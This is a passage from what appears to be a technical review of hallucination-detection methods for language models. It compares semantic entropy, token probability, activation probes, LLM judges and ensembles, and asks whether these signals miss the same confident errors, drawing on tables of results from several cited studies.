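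Their measurements inside the model avoid this problem. The subject's hidden states have about the same magnitude in associated errors as in correct answers, whereas in unassociated errors they are about 5% smaller in Llama's middle layers. The popularity of the subjects also has nothing to do with the output distribution. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, and found that correct answers and associated errors both become more common as popularity rises:

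| Llama's answers | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Together, these results make it likely that the model has learned a good deal about the people in its associated errors. They don't show which association led to a given wrong answer, because the researchers did not count how often the names appear together in the training text.

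### The share of errors affected

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. On the rest, every signal tested had an AUROC of at least 0.81. If the blind spot covers only about one error in six, a system could still catch most errors with a single good signal.

The main reply is again that associated errors make up a larger share of the errors on popular subjects. From the figures above, that share is about 1% for the least viewed subjects and 29% for the most viewed. Cheang and colleagues argue that if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors may be a substantial part of the errors they encounter. The Wikidata questions were also unusually hard. Llama answered only 29% of them correctly, and most of its errors concerned people it had learned little about.

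Associated errors matter more once a system has filtered out other errors. If a perfect filter removed every unassociated error and nothing else, 4,912 of Llama's answers would remain, and 1,406 of them (29%) would be wrong. This share depends on the labelling threshold. Many correct answers fall below the average divergence, so a lower threshold would count more errors as associated.

### The probe's remaining ability

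The probe's AUROC on associated errors is 0.69 for Llama (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72) and 0.63 for Mistral, compared with the 0.5 expected from a complete blind spot. The labelling makes associated errors resemble correct answers in how concentrated their output is, so the probe must be using some other information as well.

Cheang and colleagues respond that this is far too unreliable for practical use. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe on Llama catches 60% of associated errors but also flags 32% of correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false alarms to 23% but also reduces the share of errors caught to 43%. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors, at a threshold of 0.5, catches 87% of them and flags 7.5% of correct answers.

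These rates can show how much having two kinds of error would add to joint misses. Suppose a second signal has the same miss rates as the probes at 0.5 (40% of associated errors and 13% of unassociated ones), and associated errors are 16% of the total. If the two signals miss errors independently within each kind, they both miss 4.0% of all errors, compared with 3.1% if their misses were independent overall. Associated errors would make up 63% of that 4.0%. If both signals missed exactly the same associated errors, the joint miss rate would be 7.9%. The view that they share one blind spot predicts a rate nearer 7.9% than 4.0%, but the published AUROCs are compatible with both.

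The mitigation tests in *HACK* count against the view more directly. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of preventing errors on questions whose answers the model knew, and measured how much worse each method did on confident errors. Methods based on sampling and entropy did much worse, as expected, because closely related measures had been used to select those errors. A probe on layer 15, which was not used in the selection, did only slightly worse, and it improved when trained on a larger share of confident errors. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also reports that a probe-based method does better than existing ones on these errors.

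Prompting methods, which included asking the model to reflect on its answer, had the largest drop and prevented the fewest confident errors. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing stated confidence, and it suggests that stated confidence may miss the same errors as token probability and semantic entropy.

The probe may have done better in *HACK* because of the choice of questions. The models there could answer them correctly when asked plainly, so their activations might retain some trace of the right answer even when the output was wrong. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether their models could answer correctly under another prompt. Their associated errors may therefore mix cases where the model has also learned the right answer with cases where it has learned only the false association, and a probe might detect the first kind far more easily.

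## The view that the signals are different enough to correct one another

In *HACK*, a probe-based method worked almost as well on confident errors as on other errors. We would expect this if the signals respond to different things, so that one can catch errors that another misses. Scores of different kinds also correlate only moderately, and combining them usually improves detection, both of which support this view.

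*Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) compared uncertainty methods on six datasets and six models, with two ways of prompting. The methods performed similarly overall, but their scores correlated only moderately. In over 65% of settings, methods that sample several answers raised AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that need only one. Probes did well mainly on tests of mathematical reasoning and truthfulness, and sampling had a clear advantage only on questions of knowledge. A simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods.

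### Combining semantic entropy with a probe

Phillips and colleagues examined one such pair more closely. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and on MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical questions into open ones. For each dataset, they set thresholds on 150 questions and tested on another 150. Their combined score is a logistic regression with two inputs:

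combined risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · entropy + b · (1 − p(correct)) + c)))

Here p(correct) is the probe's output, and training sets a, b and c. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Model | Rank correlation of the two scores | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
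| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |

The correlations don't predict where combining the signals helps. Qwen has the highest correlation and gains from the combination, while Llama and Ministral have slightly lower correlations and do better with semantic entropy alone. This is less surprising because moderately correlated signals can have very different joint miss rates.

A plot of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA gives the more direct evidence. Many of the answers, both correct and wrong, have zero semantic entropy, so it cannot be used to tell the correct ones from the wrong ones. The probe gives these answers a wide range of scores and often assigns higher risk to the wrong ones.

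When entropy is zero, the first term in the formula disappears, and the combined score ranks those answers exactly as the probe does. Any improvement among zero-entropy answers therefore comes from the probe alone. If the probe also scores a zero-entropy error as safe, the error gets one of the lowest combined risk scores.

### The risk floor

Wrong answers with zero entropy pass even the strictest threshold, which limits how low the error rate can go. Phillips and colleagues call this kind of limit a risk floor.

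A second signal can lower the error rate that remains after filtering by entropy, even if the signal is not very accurate. Suppose 100 answers have zero entropy and 20 are wrong. A probe flags half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the correct ones. Withholding the flagged answers leaves 74, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 13.5%, but 16 correct answers are withheld.

The entropy-based scores also hit a floor with Ministral on BioASQ, where they could not bring the error rate down to 15%. Two of the three scores, token probability and a semantic entropy probe, vary continuously, so ties cannot explain their floors, and some wrong answers must have ranked among the safest. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for strict targets, the actual error rate on the test questions was well above the target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor and brought the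 error rate closer to the target.

This is the strongest support for complementarity in their experiments, because under a strict threshold the system returns only the answers that look safest. To lower the error rate among those answers, the probe has to catch confident errors. AUROC doesn't show the benefit. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but improved a measure of excess error across all thresholds from 0.132 to 0.114 (lower is better). However, the test set has only 150 questions. If a system answers 40 of them with a 15% error rate, it makes six mistakes, so one or two answers can noticeably change the result.

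The size of the problem also depends on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone brought Llama's error rate below 15% while returning a useful share of answers. Over targets from 5% to 30%, Gemma's actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy alone and 5.7 with the combination. For Qwen, the average difference grew from 4.5 to 7.7 points with the combination, even though AUROC rose.

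### Where adding the probe lowers AUROC

The combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone in seven of the twelve pairings of model and dataset. Averaged over the four models, its AUROC was about 0.01 higher on TriviaQA, but about 0.02 lower on BioASQ and 0.01 lower on MedicalQA. With 150 test questions, many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

In all seven cases the probe was the weaker signal, and the combination scored between the two signals. A well-fitted combination should give a weak signal little weight. This one may have relied on the probe too heavily because Phillips and colleagues trained both on the same questions, and a probe usually looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones. They acknowledge this bias but describe it as mild.

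Phillips and colleagues discuss MedicalQA as the exception. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, and neither the probe nor its combination with semantic entropy reliably brought error rates closer to their targets. They attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating a probe when the model is rarely right. The largest loss was for Ministral, where the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.569 and adding it to semantic entropy reduced the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

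The gains look much larger when token probability is the baseline. On TriviaQA, adding the probe raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81, but the probe alone scored 0.80, so almost all of the improvement came from replacing a weak signal with a stronger one.

### Ensembles of many scores

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found more consistent gains in a larger study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine datasets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long factual paragraphs, and scored the long paragraphs claim by claim. They trained four kinds of ensemble, from a weighted average to a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on uncertainty scores. For short answers, these scores included token probability, many measures of sampling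 agreement, stated confidence and P(True).

Chauhan and colleagues found that the best of four ensembles beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task. They picked the best single score using the test data, which favours the single scores, but reporting the best of the four ensembles in each case favours the ensembles. The simpler ensembles often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers to reach their full performance.

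The advantage mostly held across related datasets. When they trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on a related one, such as a second set of mathematics problems, it beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases and tied in two. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained and tested on the same dataset. They did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between models.

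The gains were small, though. On the 20 combinations with short answers, the average improvement over the best single score was about 0.03, and individual results ranged from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.066. On code, the gains were 0.01 to 0.02.

An ensemble also learns in training which score suits the task. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on one mathematics dataset and 0.64 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Semantic entropy had 0.58 and 0.82. The best ensemble reached 0.90 and 0.83, only 0.01 above semantic entropy on SimpleQA. An ensemble can do well on both tasks by relying on the better score for each, even if the scores don't correct each other's errors within a task.

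Chauhan and colleagues also tested ensembles that use only text, for systems without access to token probabilities. These ensembles beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 cases, and the researchers describe them as nearly as effective as full ensembles. On average, however, they trailed the full ensembles by about 0.03, which is as large as the full ensembles' advantage over a single score. The text-only ensembles therefore performed about as well as the best single score from the full set.

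The text-only ensembles also show that a gain of this size doesn't require different kinds of signal. They improved on their best input by an average of 0.028, although every input except stated confidence compared the same ten samples. One measure of agreement might treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers while another treats them as similar. Averaging the measures reduces such mistakes, but it would not help with an error that every sample repeats.

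Noise can account for moderate correlations in the same way. Two noisy measurements of one quantity correlate at roughly √(r_A · r_B), where r_A and r_B are each measurement's correlation with a repeat of itself. If semantic entropy correlated at 0.6 with a repeat on ten new samples, and a probe correlated at 0.5 with a version retrained on other questions, the two would correlate at about 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same thing. This is close to 0.54, the highest correlation that Phillips and colleagues observed. Combining the two would still raise AUROC, because their noise would partly cancel out. Phillips and colleagues do not report how much either score changes on repetition, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.54 and 1 is due to noise.

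None of the ensembles included an activation probe, because the four models do not expose their hidden states. Chauhan and colleagues leave open how well probes would work in an ensemble. Their results support combining signals in general, but they do not test adding a probe, which is the second signal most likely to catch a self-consistent error.

### Different methods that rely on the same cue

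Scores can rank answers similarly even when their formulas look quite different. Agnimo and colleagues found average rank correlations of at least 0.78 among three of their best scores, all of which start from token probabilities. The first is the probability of the whole answer. The second measures whether likely alternative tokens would change the meaning of a claim, and the third adjusts the answer's probability by its similarity to other samples. Agnimo and colleagues caution that such correlations do not establish whether combining scores would improve detection.

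Signals can also share a cue that has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied image-captioning models, which sometimes name objects that are not in the image. They compared two scores based on token probabilities with five based on attention or internal representations. On one model, four of the five internal signals correlated at 0.70 or above with the word's position in the caption, and at 0.69 or above with one another. Captions contain more errors towards the end, so position alone had an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best internal signal.

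To test whether the signals depended on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's name, which moved the name towards the start of the caption. They compared the effect with that of replacing those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but left the name's position nearly unchanged. Position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the drop in the risk score for the two signals based on attention, and about 20% and 67% for two signals based on the similarity of representations.

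This dependence caused joint failures when they asked a model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, so that errors appeared earlier in the caption. Both attention signals then fell to near chance. A system that used them as two independent checks would have had little protection, and tests on ordinary captions would not have revealed this.

The same study also found gains from combining different kinds of signal. With position and the two attention signals, Chen and colleagues got an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.53, compared with about 0.23 for random guessing on their data. Adding the two similarity signals raised it to 0.61, then adding the fifth internal signal raised it to 0.66, and adding the two token-probability scores raised it to 0.71. On ordinary captions, the token-probability scores added information that the internal signals lacked, even though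 the scores were weaker on their own. These internal signals are fixed formulas, not trained correctness probes, so the result may not carry over to probes on factual questions.

### When stacking doesn't help

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that combining detectors can reduce performance. They compared 22 detectors on six datasets and trained a logistic regression on the outputs of four of the detectors, using Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the datasets put both a correct and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, comparing the answer texts alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, so a detector can score highly there without measuring the model's uncertainty.

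On RAGTruth, where models generate responses from supplied documents, stacking reduced AUROC from 0.571 for the best single detector to 0.509. On HaluBench, the other dataset with freely generated responses, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an increase from 0.915 to 0.956. But one of the four detectors in the stack scored 0.966 on its own, so stacking did not beat its best input there either. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, stacking reduced AUROC from 0.729 to 0.698. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the quality of the individual signals limits detection more than the lack of a good way to combine them.

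This is weaker evidence against complementarity than it might seem. All four detectors are classifiers that read the same model's hidden states, and none uses token probabilities or stated confidence directly. On RAGTruth, two of the four were about as good as guessing, and a regression trained on 400 examples with inputs like these can easily fit noise. The result shows that stacking can't make up for detectors that fail individually, but it doesn't test combining a probe with semantic entropy on a task where both work.

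Another of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled responses. On TruthfulQA it had an AUROC of 0.27, far below chance. They attribute this to misconceptions that the model repeats with little variation, so that wrong answers look more stable than correct ones. The detector reads activations, but it fails in the way we would expect of sampling agreement. Access to activations is therefore not enough to make a signal different, because what the detector computes from them also matters.

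### Whether the gains include confident errors

Even a reliable gain in AUROC doesn't show which errors the combination catches. The AUROC over all errors is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each type of error, measured against the same correct answers. Suppose 15% of errors are confident by semantic entropy, and two different combinations each improve on it:

| | Confident errors | Other errors | All errors |
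|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| First combination | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Second combination | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Both combinations gain 0.03, about the average that Chauhan and colleagues found for short answers. The first gets better only at detecting errors that semantic entropy already detects well. The second gets better only at detecting confident errors, as the case for complementarity requires. Chauhan and colleagues don't report results for confident errors separately, so their ensembles could resemble either combination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report these results separately either.

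Phillips and colleagues come closest to measuring the benefit directly, with their plot of Qwen's zero-entropy answers on TriviaQA. But they show this plot for only one of the four models and give no AUROC or miss rate for those answers. The lower risk floor on BioASQ is indirect evidence that the probe catches some confident errors, again for one model. A direct measurement would report how often the probe ranks a wrong answer above a correct one when both have zero entropy.

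*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes methods that collect token probabilities from every sampled answer and combine them with measures of how much the answers differ in meaning. The two signals reveal different failures, but combining them may be less useful for errors that are consistently confident, which remain difficult to identify.

Chen and colleagues separated errors in image captions into two types by their likely source rather than by confidence. They replaced each image with a blank one and checked whether the model still predicted the false object at the same point in the caption. If it did, the error probably came from language patterns rather than the image. On these errors, every internal signal beat both token-probability scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 in area under the precision–recall curve. On the remaining errors, the token-probability scores did about as well as the internal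 signals, and better than some.

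## The view that the overlap depends on the kind of error

The image-caption results suggest that the overlap depends on the kind of error, which would explain why there is good evidence for both a shared blind spot and complementarity. Guesses and learned misconceptions affect a model's output differently, so two signals can both miss a misconception while one of them catches a guess. A single correlation between the signals therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test set.

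Suppose two signals jointly miss 5% of guesses and 60% of learned misconceptions. Their joint miss rate is 10.5% if a tenth of the errors are misconceptions and 32.5% if half are. Researchers can predict the rate for a new mixture from the two separate rates, but not from only one of these totals.

### The four DECK types

Chauhan sorts errors into four types by whether the model's samples agree and whether its token-level confidence is high. The initials of the types spell DECK. The examples in the table are invented and again concern Obama's birthplace.

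| Type | Samples | Token confidence | Example | Predicted to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Disagree | High | Each sample names a different wrong city, in a sentence with a high average token probability | Sampling agreement, LLM judge |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Every sample reads "Obama was born in Chicago", with a probability near 1 | Only an LLM judge with independent training |
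| Confabulation | Disagree | Low | Each sample names a different wrong city, with a low probability | All three |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Every sample names Chicago, but in varied wordings that each have a low probability | Token probability, LLM judge |

Averaging over tokens makes drift possible. The probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 1, but their per-token averages can. In the earlier example, the first model named Chicago in only four samples out of ten, yet the sentence had a geometric mean of 0.80.

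In seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the confidence axis measures P(True), which is how likely the model judges the answer to be true, rather than the probability of the answer's words. Chauhan used the score with the highest AUROC for each combination.

Chauhan suggests that a model asked about an obscure subject, such as the occupation of a little-known person, may repeat the most common answer to such questions, for example "politician", in every sample. GPT-4o and Gemini tend to do this with high confidence, which makes the error Entrenched, while Llama tends to do it with low confidence, which makes the error Knotted.

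### Joint misses on different datasets

The tests cover Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HaluEval (questions selected to provoke false answers), PopQA (questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous) and SelfAware (only its unanswerable questions). The disagreement score C_H ranges from 0.208 to 0.423 between sampling agreement and the token-level score, and from 0.044 to 0.571 for pairs that include an LLM judge.

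Chauhan's other figures narrow down how many errors both signals miss. The joint miss rate of sampling agreement and the token-level score is the share of errors that are Entrenched. C_H gives the number of Drift and Knotted errors, so the remaining errors must be Entrenched or Confabulation. Chauhan reports how many answers of each type there are, but for most datasets not how many of them are correct, so the result is a range:

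| Llama-3-8B | C_H | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.249 | 17% |
| HaluEval | 0.328 | 29–43% |
| SelfAware | 0.312 | 60–67% |

HaluEval and SelfAware have nearly the same C_H but very different joint miss rates. This is good evidence that the overlap varies across datasets, although the token-level score also changed, from P(True) on TriviaQA and HaluEval to the probability of the whole answer on SelfAware.

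The two signals share so many misses on SelfAware mainly because each of them misses most of the errors, so a higher joint miss rate doesn't have to mean that the signals have become more alike. On SelfAware, sampling agreement alone misses 62–70% of the errors and token probability misses 88–96%. If these misses were independent, the joint rate would be 55–66%, and the actual rate is at most 5 percentage points higher. On TriviaQA, the actual rate is 8.4 points higher than independence predicts.

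The mix of error types may also change with the model. On TriviaQA, the best AUROC for sampling agreement was 0.81 with Llama but about 0.65 with GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan takes this as a sign that more of the larger models' errors are Entrenched. Grading could also contribute to the lower scores. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently would be recorded as a confident error. These grading mistakes affect AUROC more when a model makes few real errors.

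### Testing the predictions with an LLM judge

An LLM judge's verdicts could contradict the predictions, whereas disagreements between the two scores could not, because those scores define the types. Chauhan finds the clearest support for the predictions with Llama on PopQA, where 72% of the disagreements between the judge and sampling agreement were Knotted or Entrenched errors, which the judge caught and sampling agreement missed.

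These percentages don't show how many errors of each type the judge missed. For Llama on TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was the judge, the published figures are detailed enough to work this out:

| Type | All answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 52 | 23 | 16 |
| Entrenched | 237 | 35 | 4 |
| Confabulation | 148 | 119 | 100 |
| Knotted | 63 | 28 | 17 |

On this dataset, the judge (a second model) flags 70% of Drift errors and 61% of Knotted errors, so it often catches errors that one of the two signals misses. But it flags only 11% of Entrenched errors, which both signals miss and for which Chauhan considers a judge the only suitable detector. With 35 Entrenched errors, this is a rough estimate, but it is far below the other rates.

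### Testing the predictions with outside labels

Chauhan's other test uses labels that describe the question and don't depend on any score. Unanswerable questions should lead to Entrenched answers, because the model has nothing to recall but may invent the same answer each time. Questions about popular subjects should also lead to Entrenched answers, while questions about rare subjects should lead to Confabulation.

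| Label | Predicted type | Answers of that type: Llama | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Entrenched | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| Adversarial (HaluEval) | Entrenched or Knotted | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Popular subject | Entrenched | 87% | 67% | 53% |
| Rare subject | Confabulation | 50% | 38% | 38% |

Chauhan counts seven of the twelve results as exact matches to the prediction. Four show a second or third type that Chauhan did not predict, and one shows only one of the two predicted types. In all twelve, the most common type is one that Chauhan predicted. This remained true in eleven when Chauhan set the thresholds on answers other than those being classified, although some types' shares changed by up to 12 percentage points.

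Four of the seven exact matches are weak evidence. For GPT-4o and Gemini on unanswerable questions, the best measure of sampling agreement was exact match, which gave every answer a score of 0. All the answers therefore fell on the side of the threshold that counts as agreement, although a score of 0 would normally suggest disagreement. The Entrenched share in these two results is therefore just the share of answers with high token-level confidence. The constant score also explains the lowest C_H, 0.044 for GPT-4o on this dataset. Sampling agreement flagged nothing and the judge flagged 4.4% of the errors, so both missed the other 95.6%.

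The other two weak matches are GPT-4o and Gemini on popular subjects. Only 45 questions are labeled as being about popular subjects, and the models' answers to them did not differ reliably from their answers about moderately popular subjects.

Another problem is that the percentages in every row include some correct answers. A correct answer about a famous person will usually have high confidence and consistent samples, so it also counts as Entrenched. GPT-4o answers 70% of all PopQA questions correctly, so the 67% for popular subjects could be mostly correct answers. Llama's result for unanswerable questions is less affected because Chauhan's grading counts 93% of those answers as wrong.

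With GPT-4o and Gemini, rare subjects led to Confabulation more often than moderately popular subjects did, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. However, about 30% of these models' answers about rare subjects were Entrenched. A subject's popularity is therefore some indication of the type of error, but not a reliable one.

### Sorting errors by what went wrong

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sort errors by their likely cause. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because its training ties him more strongly to the label. This error would be distraction by context, one of the four regimes they describe.

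To assign a regime, Tong and colleagues first test the model separately on the relevant facts. For questions with two candidate answers, this test gives a probability p that the model ranks the correct one higher. They also sample six new answers to the original question.

| Regime | Knowledge test | Wrong answers in six samples | Detectors expected to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | p below 0.25 | Any number | Comparison with outside evidence |
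| Missing knowledge | p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Any number | Sampling agreement, probes |
| Distraction by context | p above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | Keyword removal |
| Unstable inference | p above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | Sampling agreement, probes |

For mathematics and reading comprehension, the knowledge test has the model attempt a simplified version of the problem six times. In mathematics, this version contains the calculations from the reference solution, without their results or the story around them.

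Keyword removal, Tong and colleagues' own method, blanks out parts of the question one at a time and measures how much this shifts the model's preference between its answer and an alternative. It then deletes the most influential part and repeats the process. A classifier uses the results to estimate whether the original answer was correct.

Tong and colleagues compare datasets with different mixtures of the regimes, but don't report AUROCs for each regime. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the rows for probes and sampling agreement show the best of three methods. In ScientistQA, the model has to identify a scientist from clues. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

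| | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 15% | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Distraction by context | 57% | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 26% | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| AUROC, keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| AUROC, probes | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
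| AUROC, sampling agreement | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |

The two ScientistQA columns fit the predictions best. When the test is limited to questions whose facts the model knows, the share of distraction errors rises and keyword removal performs better. Sampling agreement is barely better than guessing on these questions. On GSM8K, probes and sampling agreement perform best, even though distraction still accounts for the largest share of errors. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors depend on many steps of working, so no single keyword is responsible.

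The TriviaQA results don't fit this view. Nearly half of the errors there come from wrong knowledge, which should favour methods that use outside evidence, and few come from distraction. Yet keyword removal scores 0.949, compared with 0.823 for the best method that uses outside evidence.

Keyword removal may do well partly because its classifier also uses the model's hidden states for both candidate answers. A classifier that used only these hidden states, with no keywords removed, reached 0.894 on the ScientistQA questions with known facts. Adding the changes in hidden states caused by keyword removal raised this to 0.910. Much of the lead over ordinary probes could therefore come from access to a competing answer.

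The experiments on combining detectors support the view more directly. On GSM8K, adding keyword removal to a measure of sampling agreement raised AUROC from 0.783 to 0.821. On ScientistQA, the same combination brought no gain. We would expect this difference if a second detector helps only when the dataset contains errors it is suited to detect.

The regimes are also somewhat circular, although Tong and colleagues didn't use any detector's output to assign them. An error counts as unstable if the model answers correctly in some of its six samples, and as distraction if nearly all six are wrong. Sampling agreement measures something very similar, so its success on unstable errors and failure on distraction errors are partly built into the definitions.

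### Errors that rewording can correct

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate errors by whether the model can answer correctly under different conditions. They reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to reply "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

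If no version produces the correct answer, the error is a confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty in at least one version, in which case the error belongs to a third category. "Confabulation" here refers to errors that persist, which is nearly the reverse of how Farquhar and Chauhan use the word.

Kim and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions and found that about ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. They assigned the labels once with ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The miss rates are averages over seven uncertainty-based detectors.

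| | Ordinary instructions | With the invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusions, share of errors | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulations, share of errors | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty, share of errors | 2% | 32% |
| Semantic illusions missed | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Confabulations missed | 34.2% | 50.4% |

With ordinary instructions, the detectors miss the two types about equally often. This is less surprising given that a persistent error need not be the same error each time. A model that names a different wrong city each time a question is reworded is confabulating by this definition, and sampling agreement would catch it. The category therefore combines what Chauhan would call Confabulation and Entrenched errors.

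Most confabulations move into the third category when the model is invited to admit uncertainty. The model asserts the remaining ones under every condition tested, and the detectors miss half of them. This suggests that errors the model never hedges are also harder for other signals to detect. The evidence is tentative because these are only 4% of the errors and the miss rates vary widely between detectors (standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points).

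Kim and colleagues also grouped the detectors by the kind of signal they use. Detectors that read internal states caught more confabulations than semantic illusions, while detectors based on verbal uncertainty did worst on confabulations. The view predicts this pattern. However, the verbal group contains only two methods, and one of them also belongs to the internal group.

### Recognising the type before the answer is known to be wrong

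To choose a detector by the type of error, a system would have to identify the type before it knows whether the answer is wrong. Tong and colleagues' regimes can't be used this way because their rules apply only to wrong answers and rely on reference answers. Tong and colleagues describe the labels as retrospective and not intended for assigning questions to detectors. Kim and colleagues' labels also require the correct answer. Without it, a system can check whether rewording the question changes the model's answer, but this check is just another form of sampling agreement.

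DECK types are easier to assign. Once someone has set the thresholds on labelled data, the two scores place any new answer in one of the four types. But each type can then include correct answers as well as errors, and DECK doesn't show which are which. In the TriviaQA results for Llama, 237 of the 500 answers have the Entrenched pattern, which means both scores would accept them, and 202 of these are correct. An outside check on every Entrenched answer would cover 47% of all answers to find 35 errors.

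A system could check features of the question earlier, such as how well known the subject is or whether the user has supplied a passage to work from. The second distinction matters in *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025), which compares detectors on six open models. The paper calls an answer that contradicts the supplied passage an intrinsic hallucination, even if the answer is true. An example is answering that Google was founded in 1998 when the passage gives 2001. Extrinsic hallucinations are errors in what the model recalls from training. Hajji and colleagues found that semantic entropy works for extrinsic errors but generally fails on intrinsic ones, where a score based on the model's attention to the input does better.

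Hajji and colleagues assign the type by dataset, so differences in difficulty between the datasets could account for some of this result. Their distinction has the advantage that a system can apply it before the model answers. It doesn't help with factual questions asked without a passage, though, because it classes errors as extrinsic both when the model's sampled answers about Obama's birthplace vary and when they all say "Chicago".

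## Do activations reveal errors that every sample repeats?

If all ten samples name Chicago, sampling agreement can't flag the answer, but a probe on the hidden states could still assign it a high risk of error. The three views predict different results for the probe. If all the signals miss the same errors, the probe should do little better than chance on errors that every sample repeats. If each signal catches errors the others miss, the probe should detect these errors almost as well as other errors. If the overlap depends on the kind of error, the probe's performance should depend on why the model repeats the error.

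### Matched sets of repeated and varying errors

For each question, Tan and colleagues took a model's most probable answer and then drew 15 samples. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples share its meaning, and inconsistent if any differ. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, graded the answers against the reference answers. A person who reviewed 300 of the grades disagreed with one.

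The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each dataset, Tan and colleagues built one set of self-consistent errors and one of inconsistent errors, equal in size, and added the same number of correct answers to each. They trained a separate probe for each kind of error. Each probe is a small neural network that reads the model's activations at the last token of the answer. If the sets had differed in size, a probe might have done better on one kind of error just because it had more examples to learn from.

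They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. The results for Llama on SciQ were:

| AUROC | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

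The other models show the same pattern. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC on self-consistent errors is 0.46 for semantic entropy, 0.56 for token probability, 0.66 for P(True) and 0.81 for a probe trained on the same dataset. On inconsistent errors, the same probe averages 0.91.

### Which drops the selection causes

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls because the selected errors all have zero entropy. These errors can at best tie with correct answers, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy and can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would mean that the samples agreed for about 92% of the correct answers.

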